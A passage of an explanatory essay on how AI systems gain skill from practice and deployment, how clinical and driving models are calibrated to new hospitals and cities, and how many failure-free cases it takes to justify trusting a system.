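One broad measure is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent then succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

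Skill at producing finished work, as measured by the index, rose sixteenfold in thirteen months. We can't tell from the index how much of the rise came from practice exercises, because developers also improved pretraining and the software around the models, and they may have trained on records of use. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI must improve at complex professional work at the pace of self-driving cars. A failed animation wastes some of a client's time but, unlike a driving error, puts nobody in physical danger.

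*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes Microsoft's practice environment for medical diagnosis, which is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is. The system under test receives a short patient summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. It can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A second program, the gatekeeper, replies from the full case record, and makes up a realistic test result if the record contains none. A third program compares the final diagnosis with the true one. The environment also tracks the estimated cost of the tests.

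Microsoft published the current results in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A cheaper version of the system still scored 81% on the difficult cases, so ordering every possible test does not explain its lead.

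The comparison is limited because the physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would bring in specialists for cases like these. Microsoft also introduced MAI-DxO in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models (2025)* as a way of coordinating existing models, so its score is better evidence that a model can show diagnostic skill in a simulator than that it acquired the skill there. The developers do set aside some cases for anyone to use in development.

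The gatekeeper also makes the job easier at the point where the British volunteers had trouble, because it answers each question from a doctor's written record. A real patient may be frightened or embarrassed, or forget when the pain started. Bean and colleagues tested whether software can play the patient by replacing their volunteers with a language model told to act as a person with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did, and their results on a given scenario didn't predict how well people did on it. A model that practiced on such patients might get better at interviewing language models without getting better at interviewing people.

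Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. EconoTimes reported no start date.

### Skill from use itself

A few developers already train models on data from the models' own work. The robotics company Physical Intelligence described its method in *π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and instructions into robot movements.

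The robot learns from human demonstrations, then attempts the task while a person stands ready to take over by remote control when it gets into trouble. A second model learns from recordings of this work to estimate how far the robot is from finishing at any moment. The training software labels an action as good if it brings the robot closer to finishing than expected, and as bad if it sets the robot back. The robot's model trains on all the labeled recordings, and when the robot later works, its instructions call for good actions. Labeling each action solves a common problem with feedback on long tasks. If a robot spills an espresso at the end of a two-minute sequence, you can't tell from the spill alone which movement caused it.

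On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Robots made espresso drinks for thirteen hours in one day, folded unfamiliar laundry in a home and assembled boxes for a factory. Demonstrations cannot easily produce this improvement, because a person who demonstrates well never gets into the awkward positions that a clumsy robot has to recover from. Still, somebody was watching and the worst likely result was a wasted coffee, so the training resembled a supervised apprenticeship more than ordinary service.

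The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. It learns from whether customers accept its suggestions or keep typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) explains how the company turns these responses into a score. Suppose a suggestion is worth showing only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The model then gets 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. This is positive exactly when p is above 25%, so the model scores highest by showing only suggestions above that threshold.

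Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a new version and collect data on it within about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions in total as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they did not want.

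That skill is hard to practice beforehand, because it depends on what a programmer was about to do, and only the programmer knows. The feedback is quick and plentiful, but it measures acceptance and not correctness. If a suggestion contains a subtle error that nobody notices for six months, the model has already earned its points. Kahneman and Klein's second condition can thus hold for one part of a skill and fail for another part of the same job. Both companies also collect the data and retrain the model deliberately. (Whether AI needs to learn continuously on the job, as people do, is part of the debate over the speed of AI.)

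### Whether models succeed repeatedly

Most of the results so far are average success rates, but the definition of skill also requires succeeding repeatedly. Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of attempts across ten kinds of task. One always succeeds at eight kinds and always fails at the other two, so its users will soon learn to do those two themselves. The other succeeds four times out of five at every kind, so its users have to check all of its work.

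*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the tools fail. They asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

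Over these two years, accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another try. Most coped well when a tool broke, but many still had trouble when a request was reworded. Newer models improved more at stating their confidence accurately and at following rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing a booking.

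Part of the lag comes from how the researchers define consistency. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore becomes more useful, but its score drops from 1 to 0. This definition is reasonable for measuring reliability separately from ability, which was the researchers' purpose. But it makes models that are just beginning to manage hard tasks look inconsistent, and some of that inconsistency may disappear as they master the tasks.

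Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample and that other software around the models could give different results. Two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, also wrote the essay on speed limits, and the finding fits their view that a high test score is a poor guide to usefulness at work. It gives less support to the idea that only deployment can close the gap between test scores and usefulness, because the researchers found the inconsistency by running each task five times in a laboratory. A developer can run each task thousands of times and train the model to succeed on every run.

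### When practice requires deployment

Skill needs repeated attempts with feedback, but only some skills need attempts on real cases. Even work that depends on other people does not always require deployment. The British trial produced 2,400 conversations between ordinary people and either a model or their usual sources, at £2.25 per participant, or about £2,900 in all. None of the participants was ill. A developer could pay for a hundred times as many such conversations and train a model on the parts that went wrong. Medical schools similarly hire actors to play patients.

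However, the actors are not really afraid, and they know what is supposed to be wrong with them. Deployment becomes hard to avoid when a skill depends on something nobody can stage, such as programmers' unspoken intentions or the taste of a particular audience, which Patel's video editors spend months learning. The same is true when an outcome takes years to appear, as when a contract is tested only once the parties fall out. Records can help with such delays, since thousands of past contracts have already ended up in court. But a record shows only what followed from the choice somebody made, not how a clause nobody had thought of would have fared.

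The remaining difficulty is rare events, and the time needed to learn them depends on how many systems are at work. Suppose a household robot does 20 jobs a week and a certain mishap occurs once in 5,000 jobs. One robot will meet it about once in five years. A thousand robots that pool their recordings will meet it four times a week, and once the developer has trained on those recordings, every robot can have the resulting skill, including new ones. People in a trade cannot share skill this way. But to deploy a thousand robots, the developer needs a thousand households willing to accept a machine that has not yet learned how to handle the mishap.

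## Local calibration: fitting estimates to the cases one place sees

A household robot that has learned to handle a mishap can handle it in any home, but the mishap may happen every week in one home and never in another. Much skilled work depends on estimating how likely something is. A doctor decides whether to order a scan partly by how likely a blood clot is, and a driver decides whether to slow down partly by how likely a child is to run into the road. Such estimates are locally calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the cases given a 20% chance at one place turn out positive.

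Calibration is different from discrimination, which is the ability to rank cases that turn out positive above the rest. Suppose 6% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A program that gives every patient a 6% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help decide whom to examine first. A program that gives 90% to every patient who will develop sepsis and 80% to everyone else ranks them perfectly, though its percentages are badly wrong. A nurse with time to check on five patients needs a good ranking, while a doctor who would start treatment only if the chance of sepsis is above 10% needs calibrated estimates.

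Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every estimate leaves it unchanged. A model used at a new hospital can therefore have the same AUC as before even if its risk estimates have become inaccurate.

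### How the base rate changes what an alarm means

Suppose a test flags 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). If 20% of 1,000 patients on a ward are ill, the test flags 180 of the 200 ill patients and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 healthy ones. So 180 of its 260 alarms, or 69%, are right.

In a clinic where 20 of 1,000 patients (2%) are ill, the same test flags 18 of the ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. The test's error rates are the same as they were on the ward, but a doctor who trusts its alarms as much as before will usually be wrong.

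The correction for a changed base rate is easiest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A 60% chance is odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

Suppose a model built on the ward gives a clinic patient a 60% chance of being ill, which is odds of 1.5. The ward's base rate of 20% is odds of 0.25, and the clinic's 2% is odds of about 0.0204. The new odds are 1.5 × 0.0204/0.25, or about 0.122, which is a chance of about 11%. The rule works because the odds that a patient is ill are the base-rate odds multiplied by how strongly the patient's findings point to the illness. Dividing by the old base-rate odds and multiplying by the new ones therefore leaves the evidence about the patient unchanged.

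The physician who changed hospitals can use the same rule. Her base rate for heart attacks rose from one in twenty to one in seven, so the odds are about 3.2 times as high. A patient she would once have given a 20% chance now has about a 44% chance. But she can overcorrect if her 20% already took the patient's age into account, because the new hospital's patients are older and she has made part of the adjustment before applying the rule. A model that has age among its inputs can overcorrect in the same way.

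This correction requires only one number from the new place, which the hospital can often calculate from old records before deploying any AI system. The number can then be included in a language model's prompt.

### Changes that the formula cannot repair

The link between signs and outcomes can change too. Suppose two hospitals send the same share of patients to intensive care. The first sends almost anyone with low blood pressure, while the second has few intensive care beds and treats most of these patients on ordinary wards. A model from the first hospital will overestimate the chance of intensive care for patients with low blood pressure at the second, and underestimate it for other patients there. Since the base rate is the same, the formula leaves these estimates unchanged. Correcting them means re-estimating how much low blood pressure matters at the second hospital, which requires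 data from many patients whose outcomes are known.

Hospitals also differ in what they record. If a hospital measures lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, only when a doctor suspects sepsis, the mere presence of a result is a warning sign. A model trained on that hospital's records might raise alarms about healthy people at a hospital that measures lactate in everyone, where having a result doesn't suggest sepsis.

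Sometimes the information is in the record, but in a form the model can't use. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) applied a model trained on Stanford patients to records from two other hospitals. According to *Clin-JEPA*, the model dropped every code outside its fixed vocabulary, so it processed 31% fewer coded events at one hospital and 51% fewer at the other than models trained on those hospitals' own records. In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) applied the same Stanford model at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, and could translate 98% of the diagnosis codes into the model's vocabulary but only 36% of the drug codes. Better translation tables would recover some of the rest, and making them takes knowledge of the hospital's software rather than experience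 with its patients.

### Epic's sepsis tool

The best-known failure of a medical model in new hospitals involves several of these problems. In 2018 the records company Epic released a tool that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the tool against 38,455 hospitalizations there.

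Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%. The tool raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of its alerts, 12% were right, versus 7% if patients had been picked at random. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The tool also added little to what doctors were already doing, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

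This is only partial evidence that a model needs experience of the place where it works. A wrong base rate could not have caused the low AUC, because the AUC doesn't depend on how common the condition is. The tool was bad at distinguishing patients who had sepsis from those who didn't, and correcting its percentages would not have fixed that.

Part of the problem was what Epic had trained the tool to predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The tool therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognize and when.

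The tool also used antibiotics as one of its predictors. Doctors give antibiotics to patients who they think have an infection, so this variable leaked the doctors' suspicions into the score. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) tests how much such leaks mattered, using 77,000 adult patients. With scores from the whole hospital stay, the tool ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, little better than a coin toss, with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

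Retraining the tool on Michigan's own records would not have fixed this if Epic had kept the leaked variable, because the tool would have learned to repeat what Michigan's doctors already suspected.

Still, the tool's performance varied by hospital, with studies at different hospitals finding AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results from 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences instead of chance. With so many patients, even modest differences would stand out from chance, so the 99.7% doesn't mean that the differences were huge. A study of nine hospitals suggested that the tool does worse where patients are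 sicker, because sepsis is then harder to tell apart from their other problems, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. If so, results vary partly because sepsis is harder to predict at some hospitals, and local data would make that only somewhat easier.

A tool that ranks poorly can also be useful if staff respond well to it. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reported that in a randomized study of 598 emergency patients in 2019, those whose doctors saw the sepsis alerts got antibiotics sooner.

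#### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, with a different algorithm and changes meant to fix the earlier faults. Each hospital can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the hospital's own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It had a higher AUC than the original in all four, and it remained fairly accurate when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

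The four health systems still got quite different results. The table gives figures from Wong and colleagues, who set each system's alarm at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
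| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's alarm setting of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. The base rate alone doesn't explain the differences between hospitals. Sepsis was least common at MetroHealth, but alarms there were right more often than at Michigan because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan.

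Every site had fine-tuned the model, so Wong and colleagues could not say how well it would have done without local training. Epic had changed the algorithm and the predictors at the same time, so the better results may not be due to local training alone.

Local training does not guarantee local calibration either. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the new version on about 250,000 past visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US. They then ran it on 198,494 later visits without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUC was 0.89, but its predicted risks differed from the actual risks by about 5 percentage points on average, a large gap when only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis.

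Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor ranking. A hospital can look up how often past patients with a score near 60 had sepsis, and show doctors that percentage in place of the score. As long as higher scores get higher percentages, the ranking stays the same.

### How many local cases it takes

Insurance companies have a similar problem when they set a price for a new client. The client's own claims are the most relevant evidence, but there are few of them at first, and the average for all clients is much more stable. Actuaries combine the two with a weight called credibility:

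Z = n/(n + K)

n is the number of local cases, Z is the weight on the local rate, and 1 − Z is the weight on the general average. K depends on how much of the difference between places is likely to be due to chance. For a yes-or-no outcome, K is roughly p(1 − p)/s², where p is the average rate and s is the standard deviation of the true rates across places.

Suppose 6% of patients have a condition on average, and hospitals' rates vary around that with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. K is then 0.06 × 0.94/0.02², or about 140, so a hospital's own rate gets half the weight after about 140 patients, with or without the condition. If 14 of those 140 have the condition, the local rate is 10% and the best estimate is 8%, halfway between the local rate and the general average. The local rate gets 90% of the weight after about 1,260 patients.

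A standard deviation of 2 points is realistic for sepsis. The standard deviation of the rates in the four health systems above is about 2.2 points, though four is a small sample. The University of Michigan recorded 32,642 visits in four months, or about 270 a day, so it would see 140 patients in half a day. It would have to wait for some of them to leave the hospital before it knew how their cases turned out, but a large hospital can still learn its own rate of a fairly common condition within weeks, before buying any AI system.

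Local rates of rare outcomes take longer to estimate. If the average rate is 0.6% and the standard deviation is 0.2 percentage points, K rises to about 1,490. A clinic that sees ten patients a day would need about five months of data to give its own rate half the weight.

A hospital may need separate rates for children, patients on chemotherapy and patients recovering from surgery. That increases the total number of cases it needs, because each group must have enough of its own. If one group makes up 2% of patients, the hospital has to see 7,000 patients to get 140 from that group.

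Drift is also a problem, because old cases become less relevant when a new virus arrives or the hospital opens a trauma center. If the small clinic's rate changes every season, five months of cases will always be partly out of date, and the clinic may never have enough recent ones. A hospital can also make its rate appear to change by changing a definition. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits and got rates of 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2%.

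The formula also shows how many local cases broad knowledge can replace. Suppose a model has learned from many hospitals how the rate depends on a hospital's size, its region and the age of its patients. Its starting estimate for a new hospital might typically be off by 1 point, while the plain average would be off by 2. A hospital that started from the plain average would need about 420 cases of its own to get equally close. Because the model's starting estimate is better, K also rises to about 560, so local cases get less weight.

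The credibility formula works for a single rate. It is not enough for a model that predicts from hundreds of signs, because the relationship between any of those signs and the outcome could differ at the new hospital. Researchers have had to run experiments to find out how much local data such a model needs.

### Moving health-record models to new hospitals

Most of these experiments use foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. A health-record foundation model treats a patient's record as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a blood test or a drug order. In the most common design, it learns to predict the next event, much as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text.

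In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on the records of patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019 and tested it on 53,991 later hospital stays at the University of Chicago Medical Center. They then fine-tuned it on about 7,000 Chicago stays and tested it again. The table shows the AUCs for four predictions.

| Prediction | Boston | Chicago, before local tuning | Chicago, after local tuning |
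|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of more than a week | 0.789 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.867 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

Predictions of death transferred without loss of performance, probably because the signs of approaching death are much the same in both cities. Admission to intensive care and the use of ventilators depend more on local policy and how many beds are free, so the link between signs and these outcomes had changed. A small amount of local data recovered most of the performance the model had lost on these two outcomes.

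The local data made the other two predictions worse. It came from March and early April 2020, the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, while the test patients arrived from May 2020 on. The model may have learned patterns from those unusual weeks that soon stopped holding. The pandemic also makes it impossible to separate the effects of using the model in Chicago and using it in 2020.

Other studies found that these models lose accuracy when they are used at a new site and regain much of it with local training. Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *PULSE-ICU*, pretrained a model on 57,726 intensive care stays and tested it on three outside collections of records. Before tuning, its AUC was only about 0.65. After tuning on 30% of the local data, it did better on two collections than a model trained from scratch on all the local data. The exception was eICU, by far the largest of the three, with 127,549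 stays.

That exception fits other results. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared records from Dresden and Boston and found that locally trained models generally perform better if there is enough local data. In *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026), models trained from scratch on local data also did best, and fine-tuning a transferred model closed part of the gap. So pretraining helps hospitals with few records most. A very large hospital may need it less, though it can still save the cost of building a model from scratch.

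How much performance a model loses at a new site depends on where it was trained as well as where it is used. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) trained three models, each on a different collection of intensive care records, and tested each on all three collections. One model lost 1.0 to 1.8 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) on the collections it wasn't trained on, while another lost 4.1 to 4.8. Nobody yet has a good rule for predicting this loss. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes it as an open question how similar two hospitals' patients must be before tuning an existing model beats training a new one.

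Too little local data can be worse than none. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) adapted a model that measures a fetus's head on hospital ultrasound scans to a cheap handheld probe. Fine-tuning on two images made the model significantly less accurate. Larger sets gave better and steadier results, but no set size improved significantly on the original model. In the credibility example, two cases would get a weight of about 1.4%. Fine-tuning doesn't automatically limit the influence of a few cases in this way, so developers have to limit it themselves.

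#### Whether a large enough model can skip the local step

One response is to pretrain a model on data from so many hospitals that no new one is very unfamiliar. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* describes a model that was trained on 650,000 patient stays in the US, Europe and China and could make useful predictions in hospitals it had no data from.

*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt so far, Epic's own model, which was pretrained on a collection of records covering more than 300 million patients. Given one patient's history, the model generates many possible continuations. If the patient dies within a year in 30 of 100 continuations, the estimated risk of death within a year is 30%. The model needs no separate training for each prediction. Its AUC for predicting deaths among adults ranged from 0.82 to 0.94, depending on the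 setting.

Nagarathnam and colleagues nevertheless recommend that further studies check its local calibration. The simulated futures reflect how similar patients fared across all the hospitals in the collection. If one hospital's patients do better or worse for reasons that don't appear in their records, such as a shortage of nurses, the model cannot detect this from the records alone.

Nicora and colleagues tested a compromise in Pavia. They left the Stanford model's weights unchanged, used the model only to turn each patient's record into a list of 768 numbers, and trained a much smaller local model to predict length of stay from that list. Together, the two models explained about 70% of the variation in length of stay (on a logarithmic scale). But the local model learned from tens of thousands of Italian admissions, and in the rehabilitation and oncology departments a simple count of the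 patient's codes predicted length of stay slightly better than the Stanford model's numbers. In those departments, at least, most of the useful information came from the local data.

Nearly all these studies report how well the models rank patients, but they report much less about whether the predicted percentages are right. A model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate percentages, as the sepsis tool at Mass General Brigham did. The amounts of data used in these studies are therefore only a rough guide to how much calibration needs. Correcting the percentages alone should usually take less data than relearning the ranking, because it changes less of the model.

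### Moving self-driving cars to new cities

A self-driving car also has to estimate how likely the driver ahead is to let it merge and how likely a pedestrian at the curb is to step out, and these likelihoods differ between London and Houston. Some of the differences come from traffic rules, such as whether a car may turn right at a red light, and others from unwritten local habits.

The British company Wayve had developed its driving model mainly in the UK when it started testing in the US in October 2024. According to the company, 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks, brought the model close to its UK performance (James, 2025, *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*). That is about nine hours of driving a day, which a single car could manage. Training on combined data from the UK, the US and Germany gave better results in each country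 than training on local data alone. When the model moved on to Germany, its early results were three times as good as its first results in the US.

These are Wayve's own figures, and James's report doesn't explain how the company measured performance. But they fit the pattern in the hospital studies, where a model with broad training needed little local data. The German result also suggests that a model may need less local data once it is trained on data from more places.

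Wayve then planned to take one model to 500 cities by the end of 2025 without tuning it for any region. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes the first 90 cities, in Europe, North America and Asia. Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of them, or about 13 cities, and only sparse data from partners for another 47%. The cars drove for more than 10,000 hours.

A person supervised all of this driving, and Wayve didn't say how often that person had to take over. The drives show that a model can handle an unfamiliar city's roads well enough for a supervisor to let it continue. Driving with nobody at the wheel requires much better estimates of rare dangers, because no one can correct the car when it misjudges one.

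Waymo runs driverless cars, but it still checks each new city first. *Safe, Routine, Ready*, which Waymo published in November 2025 as it entered Miami and four other cities, describes the process. The company compares the system's driving in the new city with a proven baseline and looks for local peculiarities. If any matter, it refines the software, then tests the result on real roads and in simulation. Waymo wrote that these peculiarities "are becoming fewer with every city". The company has a commercial reason to say so, but it was also opening cities much faster than before, which would be hard if each one needed extensive retraining.

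In July 2026, Quartz reported that Waymo was starting driverless service in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, at first only for its own employees. To prepare for Denver's winters, Waymo had trained the system in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York. Snow in Michigan is enough like snow in Colorado to be useful, so data for a new place can often come from similar places. In the same way, a hospital in a retirement town could start with rates from other hospitals with elderly patients.

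Waymo's remaining trouble has come from unusual conditions. Several of its cars drove into flooded roads. Over the Fourth of July weekend, a group of its cars sat in gridlock in San Francisco until their batteries ran out, even though Waymo knew the city well by then. A holiday traffic jam like that may happen once a year, so even several years in one city provide only a few examples.

### What has to come from the place

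Broad pretraining gives a model a good starting estimate for a new place and reduces how much local data the model needs to adjust. But the model can't account for how a particular hospital differs from others with similar patients, or how its staff use a certain code, unless someone has collected that information at the hospital and put it in the training data or the prompt.

Most local calibration does not have to come from deployment, though. Mass General Brigham trained its sepsis model on visits from 2023, before the model had scored any patients there. Any hospital with good records already has years of local cases when a system arrives. Enough data takes longer to gather at a new hospital, at one that has never recorded the outcome in question, or after a sudden change like the pandemic. But even then, someone can collect the missing data while doctors work as usual.

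The exception is the effect of the system itself, because old records show what happened to patients when no doctor had seen its alarms. Once doctors see the alarms, they may act differently, which can change the outcomes the hospital uses to check the estimates. For example, if an alarm gives a patient an 80% chance of sepsis and a doctor treats the infection early enough to prevent sepsis, the alarm will look like a mistake in the records.

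The error can also go the other way. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alarm prompts a doctor to order both for a patient who doesn't need them, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alarm will look correct. They thought this effect was probably small in their study, because the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version arrived and doctors were already used to the old version's alarms. The effect could be larger at a hospital that had never had such alarms.

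A hospital that retrains its model on records made after the alarms began will build these distortions into the next version. It can measure them as the 2019 emergency department study did, by comparing patients whose doctors saw the alarms with patients whose doctors did not. In that study, the system recorded every alarm but hid those for 313 randomly chosen patients from their doctors. The hospital can run this comparison only once the tool is in use.

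## Earned trust: what a track record shows and how long it takes to build

Suppose a sepsis tool ranks a hospital's patients well by risk and gives accurate probabilities from its first day in use. The tool is reliable, but the doctors don't yet have good grounds for relying on it, because as far as they know, it could miss most of the cases.

The philosopher Russell Hardin complained in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that much writing about trust is really about trustworthiness. An AI system is trustworthy for a task if relying on it would turn out well. Trust is an attitude of the people who rely on the system, who can trust it too much, as many hospitals did with Epic's first sepsis tool, or too little. The philosopher Onora O'Neill therefore argued in her 2013 talk *What We Don't Understand About Trust* that people should aim to place trust well rather than to trust more. She might,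 for example, trust a schoolteacher to teach young children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

Pretraining can make a system more trustworthy, but its track record begins only when people start using it.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts when she cannot follow the reasoning of either. She can consider how well each one argues, whether other experts agree, and each one's credentials, possible biases and track record. Goldman thought the track record might be the best evidence. A novice can use it because she can often check later what only an expert could have predicted. Few people can calculate when a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe, but anyone there can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Similarly, a patient doesn't need to understand a neural network's weights to find out whether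 she developed the illness it predicted.

### How many clean cases it takes

Suppose a system handles N cases without a failure, and each case independently carries the same chance p of failing. The chance of a clean run is then (1 − p)^N. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

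p ≈ 3/N

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% after 300 cases without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 cases are too few to show it.

If there have been some failures, the bound is higher:

| Failures in N cases | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N |
| 1 | 4.7/N |
| 2 | 6.3/N |
| 3 | 7.8/N |

For rare failures, N can also be a number of miles or hours.

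Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) to bring the upper bound on their death rate down to that level. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

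Small improvements take even longer to demonstrate. If a system were 20% safer than human drivers, we would expect about 44 deaths over five billion miles, compared with about 55 at the human rate. That gap of 11 is only just larger than chance could easily produce. The paper's abstract, quoted in full in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, concludes that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

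Kalra and Paddock were writing about proof before release. Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week with nobody at the wheel (Waymo, 2026), and at that rate they cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But Waymo can drive that far only because it put the cars into service without waiting for this kind of proof.

For some systems, even years of service are not enough to show that they are sufficiently reliable. In 1993 two papers examined software whose failure could bring down an aircraft: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. A common target for such software is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion hours without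 a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer who starts with almost no opinion about a program. After watching it run for a thousand hours without a failure, she should give it only about even odds of running for another thousand without one.

#### Starting with some confidence

An observer who already has good reasons for confidence needs fewer cases to trust a system. Suppose she knows that a self-driving system is either as dangerous as the average driver or ten times safer. Over a distance in which average drivers would have x deaths, the chance of no deaths is e^−x if the system is as dangerous as the average driver and e^−0.1x if it is ten times safer. Covering that distance without a death therefore multiplies the odds that the system is the safer kind by e^0.9x.

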